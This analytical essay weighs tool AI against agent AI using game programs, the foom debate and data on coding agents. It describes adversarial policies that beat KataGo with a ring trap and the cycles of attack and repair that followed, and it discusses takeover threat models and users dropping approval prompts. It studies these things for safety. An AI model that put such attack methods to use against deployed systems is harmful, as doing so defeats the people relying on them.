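AlphaGo Zero's network can play without search by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. DeepMind rated this player at 3,055 and the complete program at 5,185. On the Elo scale, if two players' ratings differ by $d$ points, the weaker one's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent has an expected score of 24%. For a difference of 2,130 points, the expected score is about 1 in 211,000. No one played nearly enough games to check that figure. The ratings link the two players through opponents of intermediate strength, and the formula may be inaccurate for such a large difference.

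The network was still a strong player without search, when it evaluated each position only once. Its rating was only 89 points below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier, which searched with 176 graphics processors. By the rating formula, the network would win about 37% of games against that version.

Search didn't become less useful as the networks improved. In 2016 the complete single-machine program was 1,373 Elo points stronger than its policy network alone, and in 2017 the difference was 2,130. The hardware and the search had also changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that a better network makes search unnecessary.

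### Paying for search in advance

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training it would take to do without search in Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards this small, which makes it a convenient fixed standard. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair.

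On the 9 by 9 board, Jones then varied how many positions selected versions could search per move, from 1 to 512. A program trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. A program with 100 times the training compute could therefore play without search and match one that searched about 225 positions per move.

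Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often people use the program. Suppose training costs $C$ and searching for one move costs $m$. Ten times the training costs an extra $9C$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}m$ on each move, so it pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{9C}{\tfrac{14}{15}m} \approx 9.6\,\frac{C}{m}$$

moves. If training costs as much as searching for a million moves, that is about 9.6 million moves. A service with many users, like those Drexler describes, would reach such a number quickly. For a rare question, it is cheaper to search when someone asks.

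Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training, but the two turned out to be close. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that could come up.

But all the networks learned from self-play in which the program searched 64 positions per move, so much of the extra training consisted of more searching. The experiment shows that a program can shift its searching from play to training, but not that a program could become strong without any search. It also covers only one game, on small boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result doesn't concern the trade-off between training and search.

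### Copying an engine into a predictor

A network can also acquire a searching program's skill without playing. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human chess games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years.

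Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the chance of winning that the chess engine Stockfish would report for a given position and move. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score. Its training used no reward and involved no playing of games. Its output is a list of scored options, which is what Karnofsky wanted from a tool.

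In blitz games against people, with only a few minutes per player, the largest transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2,895, which the researchers call grandmaster level. They also held a tournament against Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the ratings against people.

| Program | Source of its skill | Policy only | Value only | With search |
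|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Self-play with search | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | Self-play with search | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer | Stockfish's evaluations | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used for the evaluations | Search and a trained evaluation | – | – | 2,711 |

The transformer was about as strong as Leela's policy and much stronger than either of AlphaZero's networks without search. So a program that only learned to predict can match some that learned from their own games. The transformer was 412 Elo points below its teacher, against which it would be expected to score about 9% in a match. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't say whether a larger network would close the gap. They also warn that the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they see, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

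The comparison is cleaner within each self-play program. AlphaZero was 478 points stronger when it searched 400 positions per move than when it used its value estimate alone, and Leela was 440 points stronger. Yet Leela without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for a lot of search, as in Hex.

A smaller version of the transformer that predicted the value of each move solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, while one that copied Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. A position has about 30 legal moves, so evaluating them all gives about 30 training examples, while choosing the best move gives one. When the researchers gave both methods the same amount of data, most of the difference disappeared, so the result doesn't show that predicting values is inherently better than imitation.

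The word "grandmaster" needs some care. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid it because online ratings run well above those from over-the-board games, and no one has tested these networks in slow games. The transformer also had some help from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. It often failed to make progress in winning positions because every forced win had the same score. When it rated all of its five best moves at least 99% likely to win, its developers checked this with Stockfish and played the move Stockfish ranked highest.

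The source of the skill matters more for the debate. The positions came from games played by people, and Stockfish searched ahead from them. But Stockfish is a poor example of a system that learned by acting, because its evaluation came from an earlier version that relied on human chess knowledge, and much of its strength comes from search. A strong predictor therefore needs a good source of answers, but that source doesn't have to be an agent that learned by trial and error.

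Ruoss and colleagues see a safety benefit in this method. A copy is unlikely to do much better than its teacher, so it is unlikely to develop unexpected abilities. For the same reason, copying can't produce a system that outperforms all existing ones.

### Search-free players in 2026

Newer results show how much network quality matters. *CHSM8* (2026) introduces a chess network that people can steer with written instructions, and tests it against other public programs. Search raised the rating of one of these programs, ChessLFM, from 1,687 to 2,001, but made each move take about 30 times as long. DeepMind's three transformers of different sizes rated between 2,403 and 2,584 without search. The middle-sized one did best, although the largest had been strongest in DeepMind's own tests.

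Leela's developers train its policy to match the visit counts of its search, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The resulting networks play well without search, from a single evaluation of the board, and one of them beat a human player rated above 2,100 by five games to none, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Five games against one person are too few to establish its exact strength.

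The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search and on yet another rating scale. When Leela adopted the network design that Monroe and colleagues describe, the complete program, with search, gained over 100 Elo points and beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Better predictors have so far strengthened programs that search without replacing them.

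Searching and predicting may also be less distinct inside the networks. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks has learned to look ahead to later moves within a single pass. In some puzzles, a Leela network appears to find the winning move in its middle layers, and its final layers then replace it with a safer one. Training a network to predict a planner's choices may teach it to do some planning, even though nobody programmed a search into it.

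### Letting the copy play

Miłosz and colleagues used Leela's strongest released network to test whether a network that has already learned all it can from a searching teacher gains anything by playing for itself. They had two reasons to expect a gain. First, the visit counts the network had learned to copy are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. Second, its training games came from a player that did search, so the network will reach different positions when it plays without search, which is the problem Ross and Bagnell identified with imitation.

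The researchers therefore had the network play itself without search and adjusted it according to the results. They also penalised it for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly. After about 2,000 updates, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%. Its score on puzzles that require a forced win in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

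These small gains came from moves the network had nearly chosen before. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, it had ranked the right move second. The new training corrected many near misses, but it solved no puzzle where the original had given the right move a probability below about 5%. A longer run, or one that encouraged less familiar moves, might solve more.

Self-play could also do harm. Without the penalty, the network settled on a single line of play. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in real games, which gave it an expected score of about 18% against the original.

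In StarCraft, online learning came with a gain of more than 1,400 points over a program that had copied people. The network here had instead copied a superhuman search already trained on millions of self-play games, and its own games added little. Practice seems to matter most when the available teacher is weak or the recordings leave out situations that the learner will face.

### Creating a skill and using it

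Acting helped create most of the skills in these experiments. Playing games produced enough results for AlphaGo to learn from, and allowed AlphaGo Zero to test each improvement before building on it. StarCraft provides the best evidence that recorded games can't always replace acting, because repeated improvement failed when the program couldn't test its new strategies in play. This supports Gwern's argument about learning in domains where there is no better-than-human teacher.

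Developers could, however, let one program practise in a simulator, train a second to predict its choices or evaluations, and release only the second. In the chess experiment, the transformer needed billions of evaluations and was about 400 Elo points weaker than the program it copied. Where no simulator exists, the first program would have to practise in the real world, so copying it afterwards would not remove the risks of its training.

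These experiments don't show that a program, once it has been trained, plays better because it carries out its own moves. Search makes it stronger, often by hundreds of rating points, but a tool can also search before it answers. Removing the search makes the program faster but weaker, and the developer still has to decide separately whether it may act without approval.

The ratings of game programs weaken the claim that an adviser must be less intelligent than an agent, since the same network and search can serve as either. But they can't settle Gwern's economic argument about the cost of human approval.

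## Tests in which frozen Go programs lose

A program that earns a high rating by beating ordinary strong opponents may still have a weakness that they never find. Researchers have trained other programs to look for the gaps that Hassabis expected self-play to leave.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learns from self-play with a tree search. The attacker could practise against a copy of KataGo with fixed parameters and run its network on any position, but it couldn't see the parameters.

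The attacker's network started out random and learned by playing against the frozen copy. Training used only the attacker's own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would almost always lose to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

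A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing when it would lose on the score. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the attacker lost every game. But a new attacker, trained the same way against the patched program, found a much deeper weakness.

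A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new attacker builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the same empty points several times as information travels around the ring, and so rates the ring as far safer than it is.

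An attacker program trained to beat KataGo won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about a novice's level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. But Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

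This result counts against Gwern's expectation that exploration would fill the gaps in human games. KataGo had played far more Go than any person, but only against itself, and rings like these rarely arise in normal play.

### Repairs that last until the next attack

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the updated program when the program used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

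Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's, which had been running for 1.4 years by May 2024. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and repair themselves, with the defender playing 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The third was a new Go program built from a vision transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large groups.

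The table shows how often an attacker trained for the purpose beat each program, depending on how many simulations the program ran per move.

| Program under attack | 4,096 simulations | 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

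The extra training made KataGo harder to beat, but attackers still beat it. Each attacker used at most about a quarter of the computing that had gone into the KataGo version it targeted. Most found new forms of the ring trap, which people can counter as easily as the old one. Another attacker got the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rules then forbade it to recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move but did much worse against deeper search.

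Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and another's from 91% to 0%. The researchers then needed 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train the attacker that beat the May version.

A reader commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers' post about their work, compared this kind of repair to squeezing a balloon and attributed the weakness to convolution. That explanation is unlikely because the transformer also lost. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because training only against an equally strong opponent may give a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

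A different network may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with an older kind of layer and cut an attack program's success rate from 70% to 24%. Given how the other defences fared, an attacker trained specifically against the new network would be a harder test. The pattern also appears outside Go. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning models, describes a cycle in which each defence answers a particular attack and a new attack then gets around it.

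### Frozen tools and frozen agents

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues discuss tool AI and agent AI, so any lesson for that debate is an inference from their results.

Both programs were frozen during those 1,000 games, so the result doesn't show a program that learns beating one that doesn't. The researchers had already finished training the attacker, and only the attacker had trained against its opponent. KataGo kept losing to the same kind of trap because nothing about it changed from one game to the next. The attacker also fits Drexler's idea of a service very well, since it is a product that does one job and is useless at nearly everything else.

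The flaw would matter just as much in a tool. Many players use KataGo to analyse games, and it could recommend the same losing move to them with the same confidence.

A person who can reject the advice might do better. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not, at any point, take over some decisions and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the Go programs met this standard. Even an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. In advanced chess, by contrast, human choices eventually made strong programs play worse.

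However, the definition lets an all-knowing observer decide when the person should take over. A real supervisor would have to notice the trap while the program displayed a 99% chance of winning, without overruling it in the many positions where it was right. Someone who had heard of the ring trap could probably manage this. An undiscovered weakness is much harder to guard against, and people had been using KataGo for about three years before this one was discovered.

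### Learning during use or updating centrally

KataGo's developers pool experience, much as Drexler describes for fleets of cars. According to KataGo's training site, 1,376 people have contributed about 4.6 billion rows of training data since November 2020, and the project uses this data to train networks for everyone. Wu also added ring positions that online players had found. A user's own copy stays the same after a loss until the user installs a new network.

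Pooling works less well against attackers than against accidents. When a car makes a new kind of error, the manufacturer can find out from the car or its owner. But an attacker can lose thousands of practice games against a private copy without the developer hearing about any of them. By the time the attack appears, it may work on every copy in use.

Tseng and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They didn't test this, and the evidence is mixed on whether a program that keeps changing would be harder to beat. When Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker for newer versions of KataGo, its win rate against the old version fell from 97% to 56%. But the last attacker from the nine rounds could beat all the earlier defenders, and it won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against.

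A program that learns during use would also have to learn quickly. In the nine rounds, each repair took between 8 and 85 GPU-days to teach something a person can grasp from one explanation. A program that learned from its own defeats by the same method might lose many games before it improved. Opponents could also deliberately teach it bad habits, and the changes would take effect before any developer had tested them.

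The better choice depends on how quickly attackers find new weaknesses, how much each loss costs and how long repairs take. Suppose a service suffers $a$ new attacks a year, and each causes $r$ losses a day, at a cost of $c$ per loss, until someone fixes the weakness. If developers take $D$ days to issue a repaired version, the yearly cost is

$$a\,r\,D\,c$$

If the program instead learns during use and corrects itself after $k$ losses, the yearly cost is

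$$a\,k\,c + H$$

where $H$ is the damage done by untested changes.

In an example with invented numbers, there are 6 attacks a year, each causing 20 losses a day until the program is repaired, and each loss costs 1,000 dollars. A learning program that needs 50 losses per attack to correct itself, and whose untested changes do 500,000 dollars of damage a year, costs 800,000 dollars a year. Central updates cost 1.2 million dollars a year if each repair takes ten days, but 240,000 if it takes two. The two approaches cost the same when repairs take just under a week.

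How often a centrally updated program is vulnerable also depends on how quickly attackers find new weaknesses. If they found one every week and each repair took ten days, the program would always be vulnerable. In the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total and the repairs took 282, so a developer who had the same hardware as the attackers and spotted each attack at once would be exposed only about 5% of the time. Real repairs can be much slower. KataGo's 2024 update had about three months to take effect, while a hundred processors could have trained the next attacker in about three days.

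Repairs may be faster when developers can rewrite ordinary code instead of retraining a network. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents took turns attacking and defending the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. Each session lasted at most 40 minutes for the car and an hour for the robot. Some defences worked and others kept failing, and later attacks on the robot began to target the new defence itself. The researchers ran each contest only once, so the results are weak evidence of which side would win in the long run. But developers who can issue a repair within hours have less need for a program that changes itself during use.

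If a single loss is bad enough, neither approach is acceptable. At $10 million per loss, the learning program in the example would cost about $3 billion a year, because it has to lose 50 times to each attack before it improves. Central updates that take two days to repair each weakness would still cost $2.4 billion. In such cases, people need to find the weakness before release or stop the harmful action before it happens. Developers can look for weaknesses by training their own attackers, as these researchers did, but a program that withstands one attacker may still lose to another.

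## What Yudkowsky and Hanson inferred from AlphaGo Zero

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, nobody had yet found the ring trap, and programs of its kind looked unbeatable. Yudkowsky soon cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence about the future of AI as a whole, in an argument he had been having since 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else. Hanson expected many AI systems and firms to grow together by trading and copying each other's improvements. His view resembles Drexler's pool of specialised services, so evidence against one tends to count against the other.

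### What they expected in 2008

In December 2008 Hanson defended Cyc, a project to enter commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that architecture, the basic design of an AI system, was overrated, and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and pointed out that if Lenat was right, a better architecture was less likely to produce a sudden leap.

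Yudkowsky thought Cyc was nearly worthless and that progress would come from a few deep insights. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions both men made between 2008 and 2013, reports that Yudkowsky estimated about ten insights were missing, and perhaps only one or two. He also thought algorithms mattered much more than computing power, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a person.

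### Yudkowsky's argument

AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and it played better than they did. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence against Hanson, who had argued that the need for accumulated knowledge would keep any one AI from getting far ahead in many fields at once.

Yudkowsky also argued that, on Hanson's view, DeepMind shouldn't have been able to pull so far ahead, because a laboratory needs components that many other companies have developed. AlphaGo Zero needed very few. If nobody else could build it, he wrote, that was because Google had chips that others couldn't get, DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas, or both. In two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He had expected leaps like that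 mainly from AI that improved itself, but this one had happened without self-improvement.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but argued that people also had everything they needed to learn Go and took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Hanson could still say that the wider world contains facts that are hard to learn however fast one thinks. Yudkowsky wanted him to state that assumption openly so that people could watch for evidence against it. Yudkowsky also conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he would have expected narrow AI to be slow, specialised and dependent on a large market if even general AI had to be.

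The comparison with human knowledge is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky made it sound, because DeepMind changed the network's design at the same time, which may account for much of the gain. That supports his view that architecture matters, but the newer type of network was a published idea from outside DeepMind, and Hanson expected progress to spread this way. Yudkowsky also described the program as built entirely out of neural nets, but much of its strength comes from a hand-written tree search.

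DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last either. The company published its method, other people used similar methods to build programs such as KataGo, and by 2022 anyone could download a superhuman Go program.

### Objections from readers

The best objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post was that most of what people know comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China can't work out facts about China without reading or hearing about it, and a general AI would be in the same position. In Go, by contrast, the board and the rules contain everything a player needs.

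Another reader estimated that humanity had needed roughly 5 trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero, assuming that about 120 million people had each played two games a day for 60 years. At that rate, though, one person would play only about 44,000 games in a lifetime, less than a hundredth of the program's total. People can become strong with so little practice partly because they learn what earlier players discovered, through teachers, books and collections of problems.

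Peter McCluskey questioned a comparison between humans and chimpanzees that both men had used. Yudkowsky attributes humanity's advantage to a better brain architecture, while Hanson thinks the change mattered because it let people accumulate culture. According to Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which McCluskey cited, three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey asked why, if people had a much better general design, it would be so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that human brains take longer to mature.

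A commenter called Zvi asked which other problems AlphaGo Zero's method would solve. Go has fixed rules, no chance, no hidden information and a clear winner, so he expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes. Another commenter, gjm, doubted it because chess rewards fast search, and suspected that the best chess program might not use a neural network at all. Less than two months later AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish, as Zvi's prediction implied. Few problems outside games have all the features he listed, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting the method to work on them.

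### Hanson's reply

Hanson had already answered a similar claim about the original AlphaGo. On Overcoming Bias, he compared a Go program to a single product and a human-level general AI to a whole nation. He argued that one clever idea can transform a product but makes much less difference to a nation, which combines the work of many teams. He asked people who expected AI to be different to show, with data on software projects, that some kinds of AI advance in larger and more general leaps.

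A reader of that post mentioned a small example from Arimaa, another board game in which a program had recently beaten the human champion. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year, about 80 each from a couple of changes and the rest from many smaller ones. AlphaGo Zero's two design changes added about 600 points each. But both are game programs, so comparing them doesn't answer Hanson's question about broad systems.

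Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added another. But he argued that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and that their main difficulty is managing the complexity. To learn how complex a strong, broad system has to be, he thought people should look at systems of that kind, arguably including the human brain. He considered a single capable program that mainly uses one simple tool to be hardly any evidence either way.

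I find this convincing about AlphaGo Zero, but it sets a demanding standard.

If only strong, broad systems count as evidence, people who rely on this reply may not learn they were wrong until such a system exists. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists some evidence that could change his mind sooner, including single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance and important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. AlphaGo Zero is a fair example of such an innovation, though only for a narrow system.

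### How far one case should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the two positions. If $Y$ is Yudkowsky's view, $H$ is Hanson's and $E$ is the new evidence, then

$$\frac{P(Y\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(Y)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid Y)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. But the evidence still favours his view if Hanson's made the result even less likely.

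If Yudkowsky's view implies a leap like this in 20% of years and Hanson's implies one in 10%, a reader who started with even odds should move to two to one in Yudkowsky's favour after seeing one. But each year without a leap multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, so six such years bring them back to almost even. Hanson made this point using terrorist attacks. An occasional large attack is to be expected even if the average rate hasn't changed, and each day without an attack is slight evidence that the rate is lower.

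A participant in a 2016 LessWrong discussion of AlphaGo objected that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much". When programs beat professionals at checkers or chess, people regarded searching through many possibilities as the foundation of intelligence, so they could have made the same argument then. But those victories didn't lead quickly to general AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used DeepMind's ratings to compare the leap with the earlier trend, and discussed the figures with Cotra and Yudkowsky in a September 2021 conversation. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings that self-play may inflate, Christiano's best guess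 was about 10 years ahead.

Christiano didn't think AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's view of AI in general. Few people had worked seriously on Go, so a well-funded team had plenty of room to improve, and he expected such leaps to become rarer as a technology attracts more money. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth trends choose the measures that show them. Christiano conceded that if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at its games, progress would be extremely fast.

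### What language models added

In another conversation that month, Yudkowsky told Ngo, "I sure shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero", and said the whole deep learning revolution had also changed his views. In 2008 he had focused on self-improvement as the way AI might advance quickly, and had overlooked the more boring possibility that developers could make rapid progress by using thousands of chips. He thought his argument about self-improvement was still correct, but something else had happened first.

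This moved Yudkowsky further from Hanson on speed but closer to him on computing power. AlphaGo Zero used the four chips mentioned in Yudkowsky's post to play a match, but its training required far more. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson was right about computing power and Yudkowsky was wrong.

Language models are better evidence about unified learners than any Go program, because one model can do many different tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo later noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that GPT-3, with a simple architecture and a lot of computing power, had also beaten more specialised systems. Yudkowsky told Ngo that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", since such models were simpler and more general than he had argued for. However, the 2023 review found no clear prediction in the debate that simple architectures would generalise so widely.

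Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which undermines the lesson Yudkowsky drew from AlphaGo Zero about human knowledge. Some later game programs needed human knowledge too. AlphaStar began by imitating people. The review mistakenly says the same of OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. That program learned through self-play without human games, although people designed its rewards and some of its rules.

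Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge would matter but wrong about how AI would acquire it. A reader of his 2008 post on Overcoming Bias asked whether an AI might skip Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, but the AIs that could use ordinary writing came first.

In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson acknowledged that simple architectures were producing impressive results on a wide range of tasks, but he considered this only weak evidence about advanced AI. He noted that the best systems at the time were not much better than the second and third best and had done almost nothing to improve themselves. Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals, which is a real lead but far from the runaway advantage that Yudkowsky feared.

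### One learner or one agent

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson connected his side of the debate, that innovations rarely come in large lumps, to Drexler's argument that tasks don't have to come in large lumps. Splitting a lumpy task among several services makes the work much less efficient. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, thought many tasks would be lumpy. Shah took deep learning to show that training one system from end to end works better than a structured approach, and he expected a single general agent to outperform Drexler's services at most tasks.

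Hanson compared this with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists have found that firms do better to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and that otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He thought AI researchers were making a similar mistake about large software systems. The analogy is useful because it shows what to look for, but firms can't copy a skill between departments as easily as a single network can use it for many tasks.

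AlphaGo Zero gives Shah some support on how to build a system, but not on whether the system should act without approval. One large network can give advice, and a car built from many separate modules can drive itself. Even if Yudkowsky were right on every point he disputed with Hanson, people could still ask the unified learner to show its answer and wait for approval.

Yudkowsky argues that capability and agency go together. On 5 September 2021, he and Ngo discussed his comparison with a system that drives red cars. Even if its developers never train it on blue cars, it will be able to drive them, because the skills are nearly the same. Yudkowsky thinks that solving very hard problems and pursuing goals in the world overlap in a similar way.

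Ngo answered that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He counted this as evidence for Yudkowsky against Hanson, but also against a close link between reasoning and agency. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on masses of memorised shallow patterns, and he suspected that making it larger wouldn't by itself produce true general AI.

Yudkowsky was more open to an exception in mathematics, where he thought a system could plausibly prove theorems at a superhuman level without being agentic if something like AlphaZero's search directed its work. Science seemed more dangerous to him because it requires hypotheses about the real world and plans for experiments. AlphaGo Zero is much closer to the theorem prover because it models only the board and doesn't need to learn about anything else.

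## What deployed AI systems show

When Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about GPT-3 in 2021, people were using it almost entirely as a tool. Five years later, companies sell language models that edit files, run programs and operate other software, sometimes for days. This is roughly what Gwern predicted. But the models also became far more capable, and most of the jobs people give them look like Drexler's bounded services.

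### From predicting text to taking actions

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in human writing. Developers later added reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main language model, use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to reason.

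Like the 2016 AlphaGo, language models learned first from human examples and then from their own results. AlphaGo Zero's method, which uses no human examples, has not produced a general system.

Tests are a less reliable way to score a program than the rules of Go are to score a game, because they cover only part of what a programmer wants, and a program can pass them and still be wrong. A language model also can't usually get problems of the right difficulty by playing against itself, so developers have to find or generate them. Most models write out some reasoning and then act, without running a tree search before each action, which makes them more like OpenAI Five than AlphaGo.

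The biggest difference from Go programs is that a language model connected to a computer has some information about almost everything and can run any command the computer allows. Go programs could never show how people would supervise a system like that.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes copilots from coding agents. A copilot completes lines of code, answers questions and suggests edits, and the programmer does the rest. A coding agent takes a description of the job, writes the files, runs the code and revises it in light of the results. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, was reporting that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI, and it had changed its methods for studying that use.

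Many people still use AI as an adviser. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts about 250,000 chatbot conversations by how much of the work the person directed. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%. The AI worked this independently much more often when making presentations (59%) and converting documents from one format to another (53%), where mistakes are easy to catch and correct. These figures understate the shift toward agents because chatbot conversations leave out much of the work that people now give to them.

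### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user's approval for each action by default. This makes it close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decides whether to run each command it proposes. It becomes an agent when the user turns approval off, so the number of people who do this is a fairly direct measure of whether tools turn into agents.

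Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of that rise may come from users eventually changing a default they never liked, and people who distrust the program probably stop using it before 750 sessions. Even so, the rise is what we would expect if Gwern is right about the drawbacks of requiring human approval.

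The median turn, meaning the work done between one user message and the next, lasts about 45 seconds. Each user message leads to about ten actions on average. If a user spent five seconds approving each of ten actions, the approvals would add 50 seconds and more than double the length of a typical turn.

People who stop approving each step may still monitor the agent. New users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, with people stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking every step beforehand. Turns without approvals may also run longer, which would give people more to interrupt.

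Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. This makes it a working example of the agent that Gwern's proof requires, one that can consult a person. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has shown that it asks at the right moments.

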